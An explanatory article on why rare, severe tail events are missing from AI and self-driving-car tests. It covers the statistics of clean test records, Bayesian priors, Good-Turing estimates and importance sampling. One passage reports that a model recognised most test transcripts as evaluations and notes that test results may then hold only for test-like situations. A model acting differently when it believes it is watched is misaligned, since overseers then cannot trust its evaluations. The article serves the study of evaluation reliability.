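# Rare, high-consequence events missing from AI training environments and safety tests

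## What tail events are and how tests leave them out

Before releasing an AI system, developers test it on an artificial version of the work it will do. They test self-driving cars mostly in a simulator, a program that generates what the car's cameras and other sensors would pick up, passes it to the driving software, and moves the simulated traffic in response to how the software steers and brakes. The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) reports nearly 200 million miles of fully autonomous driving on real roads and billions of miles in simulation. Language models are tested mostly with evaluation suites, fixed sets of prompts for which a person or a program marks each response as acceptable or not. In red-teaming, people or other models search deliberately for inputs that make a system fail. AI agents, which are language models that can run code, edit files or send messages, are tested on tasks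 in a sandbox, a closed environment where their actions don't affect real systems. Developers train systems in much the same settings, so whatever the settings lack is missing from training too.

A tail event is one that is very unlikely on any single run but does great harm when it happens. A run can be a mile, a conversation or a task. Tests of all these kinds contain few tail events and often none, which matters because of how people want to use the results. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues distinguish two purposes of AI companies' pre-release tests. One is to stress a model in situations it will hardly ever meet. The other is to forecast which misbehaviours users will encounter and how often, which means applying results from the test distribution (the mix of situations a test presents, with their frequencies) to the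 deployment distribution (the mix the system meets in real use).

The usual forecast assumes that performance on the test data sets an upper limit on the risk in use, as *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) states explicitly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between test performance and risk in use, and missing tail events can cause such a gap.

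### Two kinds of tail

Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, explains the problem with a lottery in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. Someone who tried to learn Powerball's payouts from the records of a million tickets would probably see no prize of $1 million or more, since the odds of the grand prize are about 1 in 292 million. Yet the largest prizes are the reason people buy tickets. Severe crashes can be missing from test data in the same way, except that they are large losses rather than large prizes.

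The word "tail" covers two patterns here, and a system can face either or both. The first concerns the size of events. The textbook page *Tail Events and Black Swans* gives the example of forest fires, where a few enormous fires may account for most of the forest that burns. It contrasts them with shark attacks, where a shark can hurt only a few people at a time, so the total is the sum of many similar attacks. The second pattern concerns the variety of events. Liu and Feng (2022), in *“Curse of rarity” for autonomous vehicles*, describe the "long-tail challenge" as a seemingly endless supply of low-probability situations that a car has to handle, which are significant together even though each kind is negligible by itself.

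A tail event has to be both rare in the world and severe, so it is not quite what engineers mean by an "edge case". Koopman uses that term for anything under-represented in a system's training data, however common it is in the world. For example, Koopman's team once found a perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain and no construction zones. Raincoats are common, so a person wearing one is not a tail event.

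### Expected harm

Since tail events combine low probability with high severity, an estimate has to keep track of both. In the European Union's AI Act, as the European Commission's *Article 3* page gives it, "risk" means the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. Written out over all the situations a system might meet, the average harm from one run is:

Expected harm per run = Σ P(situation) × P(failure given the situation) × severity

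The sum includes every situation exactly once. Vehicle engineers use nearly the same formula. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) multiplies how often a scenario occurs by the chance of a crash in it and by the consequences of that crash, then adds up the results across all the conditions the vehicle is designed for. A scenario missing from the catalogue adds nothing to this total.

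P(situation) comes from the deployment distribution. For cars, engineers can estimate it by recording many kilometres of ordinary driving and counting how often the situation occurs. But exposure depends partly on the system itself, an objection that *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) raises against one earlier model of this kind. A car that keeps a long gap to the vehicle ahead will meet fewer emergencies than one that tailgates, so figures from human drivers apply only roughly to automated cars.

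Tests measure P(failure given the situation) more directly than the other factors, and it often helps to split it into parts. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses the probability of a hazardous behaviour in the scenario, the probability that the behaviour leads to a collision, and the probability that the collision injures someone. Engineers can also work backwards from a tolerable injury rate to how often the car may behave hazardously.

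Severity needs a unit, such as injuries or money, and tests of language models are weakest at measuring it. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass/fail proportions. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those include a principled reason for the levels used. A typical benchmark score is therefore the middle factor of the formula, averaged over the prompts the designers happened to collect.

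### Four ways an event goes missing

The simplest reason a test misses an event is that it has too few runs. An unsampled event is one that the test could have produced but did not. In a driving example from Koopman's (2018) slides for a NASA workshop, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and testers drive it for a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each turning up once per 100 million miles, the testers see every kind about ten times and can fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each turning up once per 100 billion miles, they see about 1% of them, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

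The same arithmetic limits tests of software agents much sooner, because a task costs more to simulate than a mile of driving. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports simulations of the model's behaviour on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. A failure that occurs once in a million tasks would have roughly a 5% chance of appearing at least once in that many. More runs would help, as would sampling dangerous cases more often and reweighting the results.

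An excluded event is one that the environment cannot produce, so its probability in the test is zero however many runs are made. According to Waymo, most driving simulators are trained only on data that a company has collected on the road, which limits what they can simulate. Excluded events need not be as odd as the tornado and the elephant that Waymo has shown in its newer, generative simulator. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, note that driving models calibrated on real data often fail to reproduce realistic collision rates, largely because they represent the extremes of driver behaviour badly. If the simulated drivers never brake or swerve beyond a certain range, crashes that begin with a sharper swerve cannot happen, however many miles are simulated. A simulator that can produce an elephant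 on request fixes the exclusion, but it doesn't show how often a car will meet one, so P(situation) has to come from another source.

Tests of agents often miss tail events because they leave out a tool the agent can use. Williams and colleagues test a new model by replaying recorded conversations from an older one and having the new model write the next response. If the new model can make payments and the old one could not, no recorded conversation contains a payment, so no replay can contain a disastrous one. The researchers concede that where new abilities bring new tail risks that old conversations do not draw out, even skewing the sample towards dangerous cases would be insufficient. The exclusion is broader in the benchmarks Yu and colleagues reviewed, 68% of which consist of isolated single exchanges and so cannot include a failure that takes twenty steps to develop.

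An event can also appear in a test without its consequences. A driving simulator that stops at the moment of contact records the collision but not the injuries or any second crash that would follow. Severity then has to be estimated from other sources, and *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* uses accident statistics and separate crash simulations. Sandboxes for software agents leave out consequences on purpose. Williams and colleagues point out that an unreleased model with access to live systems might leak sensitive information or do damage during a test meant to forecast such harm, so they have a second language model write the replies that real tools would have returned. If the agent under test issues a command to delete a customer database, it gets a plausible reply, but no real data is lost. A grader can still count the deletion as a failure, but its severity depends on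 backups, customers and other connected systems, which are part of the simulation only if someone adds them.

In the last kind of omission, the test includes the event, but the system recognises that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into real use and evaluations, it labelled 99.5% of those from a private test of coding agents as evaluations, against 5.4% of those from real ChatGPT traffic. Tests were often recognisable by their format, such as a request to produce a file called solution.py. Recognition does not prove that a model behaves differently, but the measured failure probability may hold only for situations that look like tests.

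Driving software could fail in a similar way without anything like suspicion. Designers who want to test braking might build simulated scenarios in which almost every pedestrian waiting at the kerb steps into the road. Software tuned on those scenarios could learn to brake for the look of a simulated pedestrian, and so score well but handle real pedestrians worse. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* states more generally that when behaviour depends on a feature that is rare in tests but common in use, test results carry little information about the risk.

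### Frequency against harm

An example with invented numbers shows how much harm a test can miss when it omits tail events. In ordinary situations, a system fails 1 time in 10,000, and each failure has a severity of 1. One situation in 100,000 is a tail situation, where the system fails 30% of the time and each failure has a severity of 100,000. The arithmetic is easiest to follow over ten million runs.

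| | Ordinary situations | Tail situations |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 9,999,900 | 100 |
| Failure probability | 1 in 10,000 | 30% |
| Failures | about 1,000 | 30 |
| Severity of each failure | 1 | 100,000 |
| Total harm | about 1,000 | 3,000,000 |

A test without the tail situations would count about 1,000 failures when the true number is about 1,030. Few evaluators would notice that 3% error in the frequency of failure, but the same test would measure the harm as 1,000 when the true figure is 3,001,000, an understatement of about 3,000-fold.

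The result also holds at less extreme severities. In this example, the tail contributes more harm than everything else combined once a tail failure is more than about 33 times as bad as an ordinary one. If it is 100 times as bad, leaving out the tail understates total harm by a factor of four.

An analyst who knows about the tail can still underestimate expected harm by averaging failure probability and severity separately. Across all situations, the mean failure probability is about 0.000103 and the mean severity is about 2. Their product is roughly 0.0002 per run, while the true expected harm is 0.3. Multiplying the two averages ignores the fact that the system fails most often in the situations where failure does the most damage. The analyst has to multiply within each situation first and then add up the results.

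Good current methods also can't detect failures this rare. The tail failures in the example occur about once in 333,000 runs. In the experiments reported in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's replay method could detect behaviours only down to a rate of about one in 200,000 messages.

### When tests overstate failure

Tests can also overrepresent rare, dangerous prompts. Evaluators who know these prompts are rare often fill a test suite with them, so the failure rate applies to the suite and not to ordinary use. OpenAI builds one set of difficult prompts from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 gave an unsafe response 16.9% of the time on the violence prompts in that set. In the ChatGPT traffic they sampled, the rate was 13.7 per 100,000 turns, some 1,200 times lower.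 OpenAI warns in the GPT-6 Astra system card that error rates on such prompts are not representative of average traffic.

Yu and colleagues suggest treating benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on the risk in deployment and adding a safety margin. But for the violence prompts, the benchmark rate is far higher than the frequency of failures in deployment. Their other suggestion, to weight each failure rate by how common such prompts are in real use, fits better. However, a failure rate of zero stays zero after weighting. GPT-5.4 produced no unsafe responses to the extremism prompts in the same set, but it produced 4.6 per 100,000 turns in real traffic.

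A single test suite can lead testers to overstate how often a system fails and also understate the expected harm. Suppose testers give the invented system above a set of hard but ordinary situations, and it fails 5% of them. They would overstate the frequency of failure almost 500-fold. If each failure had severity 1, they would estimate expected harm at 0.05 per run, a sixth of the true figure.

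## What a clean test record can and cannot prove

A system that completes 1,000 test runs without a failure might have a failure probability of zero or of 1 in 10,000 per run. Even at 1 in 10,000, it would have about a 90% chance of completing all 1,000 runs without a failure. A clean record rules out only failure probabilities high enough that they would almost certainly have produced a failure during testing.

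### The rule of three

If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p for which that chance is below 5%. The largest value they can't reject satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n clean runs, then, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have operated on more than 30 patients.

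The upper bound on the risk is often much higher than a clean record suggests. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan. None of the first 167 patients has a serious reaction, so the upper bound is 1.8%. The old agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients. The clean record therefore can't rule out that the new agent causes serious reactions 12 times as often as the old one.

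The number of clean runs a developer needs depends on the maximum failure rate allowed. Engineers of safety-critical equipment use "safety integrity levels", which *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) describes as ranges of failure probability. The lowest level allows a system to fail at most 10% of the times it has to act, and the highest allows at most 0.01%. By the rule of three, a developer needs about 30 clean runs to support a claim to the lowest level and about 30,000 for the highest. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies' safety frameworks promise to avoid outcomes such as "large-scale catastrophe" without giving a maximum probability, which leaves no way to work out how much testing would be enough.

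Self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no deadlier than human drivers (Kalra and Paddock, 2016, *Driving to Safety*, RAND Corporation). This figure comes from dividing 3 by the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo's cars have driven nearly 200 million driverless miles, which is still too few.

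Kalra and Paddock call this a lower bound because it assumes that nobody dies. After a single death, the same claim would take about 435 million miles. A test with an 80% chance of detecting that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers would take more than 11 billion miles. Milder outcomes can be tested with far less driving. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers on injuries.

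Aircraft software has even stricter targets. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running in parallel would take 114 years. Because the target requires a certain number of runs, testing faster than real use can shorten the wait. If a system received only one input a month, and testers could check each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that the million years would shrink to 16 days. Testing at that speed would not shorten the wait for flight controls, which already handle ten or more inputs a second. Testers can check single answers from a language model in large numbers, but agent tasks that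 last for hours take too long to repeat as often.

### Right on average, usually too low

Plain sampling, also called naive Monte Carlo, means running a system under its ordinary conditions and dividing the number of failures by the number of runs. Over many repetitions of the test, these estimates average out to the true failure rate, but when failures are rare, most individual estimates are too low.

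If the true failure probability is 1 in 10 million, a tester who makes a million runs has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures and estimating the probability as zero. If the tester does see a failure, the estimate will be 1 in a million or more, which is at least ten times too high, so no possible result of this test gives an estimate close to the true value. If a hundred laboratories each ran the test, about 90 would report zero, and someone would have to pool all hundred reports to get a roughly correct estimate.

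A laboratory on its own would need to see many more failures. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a rate to within 20% takes about 96 failures. At the rate of deaths in human driving, seeing that many would take 8.8 billion miles. For the system with a failure probability of 1 in 10 million, it would take nearly a billion runs.

### Releasing only after a clean test

The bias gets worse if developers release a system only when it passes. A system that fails once in 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of passing a 1,000-run test (0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times). If it doesn't pass, the developers may change something and test again. Even if the changes have no effect, the system has a 60% chance of passing by the second attempt and a 90% chance by the fifth.

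Suppose half of 100 candidate systems fail on average once in 1,000 runs, and the other half once in 100,000. If each system is tested once for 1,000 runs, about 18 of the worse systems will pass with no failures, along with nearly all of the better ones. The systems that pass fail about once in 3,600 runs on average, compared with once in 2,000 for the whole group, so the test is a useful filter that removes almost half of the risk. It is a poor measure of the remaining risk, because every released system has a record of zero failures. Developers could get an unbiased estimate by running a fresh test after deciding to release a system and publishing the result whatever it is.

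Reporting the rule-of-three upper bound instead of a zero failure rate helps, but selection can make that bound misleading too. If every candidate has a true failure probability of 5 in 1,000 per run, fewer than 1% will pass a 1,000-run test, but each one that passes will have an upper bound of 3 in 1,000. The 95% confidence level describes how often the test catches systems worse than the bound. The probability that a system that passed is within the bound is a different quantity, because it also depends on the candidates' failure rates before selection.

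### Where the prior does the work

Bayesian methods include that starting information explicitly. The assessor begins with a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates that represents the assessor's beliefs before testing. The assessor then updates the prior with the test results.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) first tries a prior meant to represent complete ignorance. With this prior, a program that has run for t₀ hours without a failure has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for another t hours without one. It therefore has an even chance of running without failure for at least another t₀ hours. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 10,000 is 1 in 11.

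An assessor who starts out more confident needs less testing, but then most of the final confidence comes from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini imagine someone who wants a 50% chance that a program will run for a million hours without failing, but who can test it for only 1,000 hours. In one of their solutions, the assessor must put the chance at 45.8% before any testing, and 1,000 hours without a failure raise it to 50%.

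When a test record contains no failures, the choice of prior largely determines the estimated risk, even if the prior is meant to be neutral. Winkler and colleagues applied a family of supposedly "noninformative" priors to the 167 patients and found that the upper limit on the risk could be anywhere from almost zero to 1.8%. Such priors usually lead to similar answers when the data include many failures.

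Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only a limited belief from the assessor, such as 90% confidence that a car meets its design goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers. Of all the priors consistent with that belief, the method picks the one that gives the least confidence in the car's safety after testing. Under that prior, the car either only just meets its design goal or is very slightly deadlier than human drivers.

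An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car meets its design goal has odds of 9 to 1, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1. To raise confidence from 90% to 95%, road testing has to multiply the odds by only about 2.1, which takes 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence has odds of 1 to 9, so testing has to multiply them by 171 to reach 19 to 1, which takes 476 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles lies between the two. No amount of driving without a death can support a claim stricter than the design goal, because the assessor started with no grounds for believing the car is safer than that.

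One objection is that a developer can shorten the test by claiming more confidence in the vehicle. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a mailing-list post, argues that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions that justify some confidence before it goes on the road, so ignoring those precautions would be less realistic. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the confidence could come from simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional methods.

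A developer's track record provides weaker support. Littlewood and Strigini show that, with no prior knowledge, ten successes in ten projects justify only an 11 in 12 chance that the next will succeed. A strong prior also loses its advantage once people die. For a fleet with 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues' method requires 79 billion miles to support a death rate 20% below that of human drivers, while Kalra and Paddock's method requires about 5 billion.

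Using an upper bound as if it were the best estimate can make a real danger look less likely. In a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, one newborn girl was the first baby to test positive, after about 13,000 correct negatives. When Winkler and colleagues used the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate, they calculated a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. With their best estimate of the rate, the chance was 5.3%. The bound gave a lower figure because overstating the false-positive rate makes each positive result look less likely to be real. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out another problem, which is that combining several bounds compounds the pessimism beyond the intended 5%.

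### Events the test cannot produce

All these calculations assume that the test presents the same mix of situations as real use. Martyn Thomas made this point about the RAND figures in a mailing-list exchange, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* (2016). A colleague had read from RAND's graph that a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates, and Thomas added that the miles had to be driven "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as those human drivers face.

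For excluded events, which the test can't produce, it is possible to show exactly why more testing doesn't help. Let q be the share of real use that consists of excluded situations. The overall failure probability in use is then:

P(failure) = (1 − q) × p(included) + q × p(excluded)

Here p(included) is the failure probability in situations the test can produce, and p(excluded) is the failure probability in the others. The chance of n clean test runs is (1 − p(included))ⁿ, which does not depend on q or p(excluded). A clean record is therefore equally likely whether the system handles every excluded situation or fails in all of them. A Bayesian assessor's beliefs about the excluded situations do not change after the test, unless the assessor has some reason to link the two kinds of situation.

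The rule of three still limits p(included) to about 3/n. But p(excluded) could be as high as 1, so the upper bound on the overall failure probability is about 3/n + q. As n grows, this bound falls towards q. The table shows what happens if one situation in 10,000 is excluded.

| Clean test runs | Upper bound for included situations, per million runs | Upper bound for all real use, per million runs |
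|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 300,000 | 10 | 110 |
| 30,000,000 | 0.1 | 100.1 |

An evaluator who ignores the excluded situations would report the figure in the middle column. After 30 million runs, that figure is very precise but could be 1,000 times too low, because it covers only the situations that were tested. To lower the figure in the right-hand column, the evaluator has to estimate q from records of real use or find a way to test the excluded situations.

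An assessor sometimes has grounds for linking tested and untested conditions. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city and is about to move to another. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, all of those miles count as evidence there and the car needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% confident, the car needs another 19 million miles without a death. At 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, which is more than the first city required.

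Beyond a certain point, extra clean miles in the first city increase the number of clean miles needed in the second, because under the worst-case prior, such a long clean record makes it more likely that the first city was easy to drive in.

### Failures of a kind not yet seen

After developers fix the failures a test finds, they still need to know how much risk remains from other kinds of failure. In 1953, the statistician I. J. Good published an estimate, which he credited to Alan Turing, of the probability that the next run shows a type of failure not seen before. That probability is roughly the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of runs. If 12 types have each appeared exactly once in 2,000 runs, it is about 12/2,000, or 0.6%.

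To see why this works, suppose type i occurs with probability pᵢ on each run. The chance that the next run shows a type absent from the first n runs is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ over all types. The expected number of types seen exactly once in those n runs is the sum of npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing this by n gives almost the same sum as before, so the number of types seen exactly once, divided by n, estimates the total probability of the types not yet seen.

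Fixing known failures doesn't reduce this remainder. If those 2,000 runs contained 60 failures, and the developers perfectly fixed every type they had seen, the failure rate would fall from 3% to about 0.6%.

The estimate also distinguishes the two cases in Koopman's example of a billion-mile road test. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, almost none appear exactly once, so the estimated chance of a new kind is close to zero. If there are 100,000 kinds, about 990 appear exactly once, so the estimate is one new kind every 1.01 million miles, the same distance Koopman gives between surprises after the repairs. Each repair removes only one of the 100,000 kinds, so the next surprise will almost certainly be one of the others.

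The Good-Turing estimate does not measure how severe the unseen failures are, and it covers only events the test could produce. If the test has found no failures, the estimate is zero, which is no more informative than the zero from plain sampling.

Software testing records fit Koopman's longer list better than the shorter one. Littlewood and Strigini describe tests of a command and control system in which developers fixed each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

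Butler and Finelli estimated how long finding and repairing faults would take to reach aircraft standards. They fitted a trend line to the falling failure rates of six experimental programs and extended it. By this estimate, finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. They also assumed that every repair works. But a repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much damage a bad repair can do.

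### When a few failures do most of the harm

A count of failures does not show how severe they were. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examine a monitor that can override a self-driving car's planned manoeuvre. In their example, the monitor makes four mistakes in 50,000 decisions: two needless interventions and two failures to intervene. A log that recorded only "four failures" would not distinguish a pointless stop from a missed hazard. They found that conclusions drawn from such logs can be dangerously optimistic, even when assessors try to be cautious.

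Even if the severity of every failure is recorded perfectly, the average loss can mislead when the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that very large losses are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Suppose the smallest loss is 1 and the probability of a loss greater than x is 1/x^1.1. The true mean is 11. Among 1,000 failures, the largest loss will typically be around 500, yet losses larger than that account for more than half of the true mean. The estimate is again right on average but usually too low, because most samples of 1,000 have an average well below 11, while a few contain an extremely large loss and have an average far above it.

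Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb applied this reasoning to about 2,000 years of wars in *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts* (2016). They modelled the largest death tolls with extreme value theory, which extrapolates from the most extreme observations, and concluded that the true mean death toll is considerably higher than the average for recorded wars.

Severity can't grow without limit, and Cirillo and Taleb build a limit into their model because a war can't kill more people than are alive. But the higher the limit, the less it lowers the true mean. In the illustration above, capping losses at 1,000 lowers the true mean from 11 to 6, close to what a typical sample would show. Capping them at 8 billion lowers it only to about 10.

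The harm some AI systems can do has a low limit. A crash involving one car can injure only so many people, and a company can forbid an agent to spend more than $1,000 on a task. Such a limit makes a clean record much more useful, because after n clean runs, expected harm per run is at most about 3/n times the maximum severity, as long as the test excluded nothing. With a maximum severity of 100,000, a million clean runs would put expected harm at no more than 0.3 per run. Without a maximum, a clean record of any length sets no upper bound on expected harm, because a still rarer failure could be bad enough to exceed any bound.

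The limit has to apply to everything that can fail together. A faulty update could cause crashes across a fleet within the same hour. With a spending cap of $1,000 per task, 10,000 copies of an agent could still lose $10 million by making the same mistake.

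## How rare-event sampling works and where it fails

Plain sampling takes many runs to measure a rare failure because failures turn up only at their ordinary rate. If each run fails with probability p, an estimate from n runs has a standard error of about √(p/n). Dividing by p gives the relative error, about 1/√(np). A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, or about 100/p runs. *Monte Carlo* (Owen, 2018) gives a figure of about 100 billion runs for a one-in-a-billion event.

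Rare-event sampling methods make failures common during the test, then correct the estimated failure rate to account for this. They can cut the number of runs needed by a factor of thousands or more, but they can also give an estimate that looks precise and is badly wrong.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws test cases from an altered distribution, called the proposal distribution, in which failures are common. Let f(x) be the ordinary probability of case x, and g(x) its probability under the proposal. The failure probability is the sum of f(x) over all the cases that fail. Multiplying and dividing each term by g(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

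p = Σ f(x) = Σ g(x) × [f(x)/g(x)], summed over the failing cases

The right-hand side is an average under the proposal, so the tester can estimate it by drawing n cases from g, adding up the weights f(x)/g(x) of the failures, and dividing the total by n. If the proposal makes some failure 1,000 times as common as it really is, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure.

Suppose, for example, that a number X measures how extreme a run's conditions are. X follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the system fails whenever X is above 5. The true failure probability is about 2.9 in 10 million. If a tester instead draws from a bell curve centred at 5 with the same standard deviation, about half of the draws will be failures. Each failure is then weighted by e^(12.5 − 5x), where x is the value drawn, so a draw at 5 counts as about 4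 millionths of a failure and a draw at 6 as about 25 billionths. With 10,000 draws, the relative error is about 2.4%. Plain sampling would need about 6 billion draws to reach the same relative error.

The ideal proposal would draw only failures, in their ordinary proportions. Every weight would then equal p, and a single draw would give the exact answer. But as Wang, Katsevich and Tong (2026) explain in *Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events*, the density of this proposal depends on p, the number the tester is trying to find. The tester also can't practically draw from it by running the ordinary test and keeping the failures, because failures would still occur only at the ordinary rate. In practice, testers use a proposal they hope is close to the ideal.

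### When the proposal misses part of the event

Now suppose the system also fails when X is below −5, and the tester doesn't know. The true failure probability doubles to about 5.7 in 10 million. If the tester again takes 10,000 draws from the bell curve centred at 5, the chance that any of them falls below −5 is about 1 in 10^19. The estimate will again be about 2.9 in 10 million, half the true value. Its apparent relative error will be 2.4%, which puts the true value more than 40 standard errors away.

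In theory the estimate is still right on average. About once in 10^23 draws, the proposal produces a value below −5, and that draw has a weight of around 4 × 10^16, enough to make up for all the times it was missing. Accounting for such draws, the standard error of the estimated probability is about 1,900, even though a probability must lie between 0 and 1. But the tester calculates the standard error from the draws that occurred and gets about 7 in a billion. If the proposal could not produce values below −5 at all, the estimate would be wrong even on average, and Wang and colleagues point out that this bias does not shrink as the number of draws grows.

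Choi and Glynn (2025) show in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* that when a sample is too small for its proposal, the estimate either comes out as zero or settles on the probability of a smaller event contained in the real one. In the example, the smaller event is "above 5". According to *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), importance sampling with too few draws systematically underestimates the probability, because the draws with most of the weight have not yet appeared.

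Under a well-known rule by the mathematicians Sourav Chatterjee and Persi Diaconis, about e^D draws are needed, where D measures how far the proposal is from the ideal one. D is the average, over failures in their ordinary proportions, of the logarithm of the ratio of the ideal density to the proposal's density. For the two-sided example, that logarithm averages about 1 for failures above 5 and about 53 for failures below −5. D is therefore about 27, which implies roughly 500 billion draws. Even that many draws would almost certainly include nothing below −5.

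Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, prove an exact condition that explains the discrepancy. The number of draws has to be large compared with the density ratio itself for nearly all failures, which here means about 10^23 draws. An average of logarithms can hide a large group of failures that don't meet this condition. Chatterjee and Diaconis's full theorem also allows for variation in the ratio, which the short rule leaves out. With either result, the tester can't calculate the required number of draws without already knowing about the failures below −5.

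### Effective sample size

The usual health check on importance sampling is the effective sample size, which measures how evenly the weight is spread over the draws:

Effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size is n if all n weights are equal, and close to 1 if one draw has nearly all the weight. Owen uses it to detect a bad proposal distribution in a simulation of a software project with ten tasks. The project takes about 18 days on average, and the aim is to estimate how often it takes more than 70. Owen first made every task four times as long on average. The effective size of a sample of 10,000 was only 4.9, and one run had 43% of the total weight. Stretching only the four tasks that determine the finishing date worked much better. With 200,000 runs, the effective sample size was about 7,500 and the estimate was 3.2 in 100,000,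 with a variance about 1,200 times lower than that of plain sampling.

The check does not detect the problem in the missed-region example. If runs where the system succeeds are given zero weight, the effective sample size is about 1,500 out of 10,000 when the system fails only above 5. It is still about 1,500 when the system also fails below −5, because the draws and their weights are the same.

*Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (Xu, 2026), a paper on neural networks that learn to draw samples from a given distribution, gives a more extreme case. Xu built a target with eight separate clusters and a sampler that reproduced one of them exactly. The effective sample size was about 99% of the maximum, although the sampler missed 87% of the target's probability. Networks that Xu trained in the ordinary way did nearly as badly. They reached two of the eight clusters and missed 78–87% of the probability,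 but their effective sample sizes were 91–97% of the maximum. Xu proves that a sampler that is perfect on part of the target and never visits the rest always gets the maximum effective sample size, however small that part is. The effective sample size does fall when a sampler visits every cluster but in the wrong proportions, because the weights then differ from cluster to cluster.

Xu's alternative is to search for clusters separately. The search starts from many scattered points, climbs from each to the nearest peak, and estimates how much probability lies around it, then compares these amounts with how often the sampler visits each peak. On artificial targets, this estimated the share of probability the sampler missed to within 0.001, using 2.7% of the computation needed to train the sampler. But with 1,000 starting points, the search is likely to miss any peak that fewer than one start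 in 1,000 would reach, however much probability the peak holds. Xu also proves a general limit. For any finite number of evaluations, there are two targets that match at every point evaluated, even though the sampler misses almost none of one and almost all of the other.

### Covering the whole space

A tester who knows about both failing regions can draw half of the cases from a bell curve centred at 5 and half from one centred at −5. This gives the correct answer and brings the relative error back to 2.4%. Such mixtures can have many components. Owen mentions a study of an electrical grid with about 5,000 ways to fail, and notes that a mixture can oversample each failure mechanism "that we know of".

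A defensive mixture takes a fixed share of the draws from the ordinary distribution, which gives some protection against unknown mechanisms. If that share is a tenth, g(x) is never less than a tenth of f(x), so no weight can exceed 10. In the two-sided example, a draw below −5 would have a weight of about 10 instead of 4 × 10^16. The tester would still be unlikely to see one, because it would occur only about once in 35 million draws.

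With bounded weights, it is possible to calculate an upper limit on the failure probability from a finite number of runs. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, prove that, with confidence 1 − β:

p ≤ average + √(2V ln(2/β)/n) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(n − 1))

The average is the importance-sampling estimate, V is the observed variance of the weighted results, and W is the largest possible weight. In a simulation of a small drone that had to stay within a range of heights, a million runs gave an upper limit of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% for a standard limit from plain sampling. The true rate was about 1.37%.

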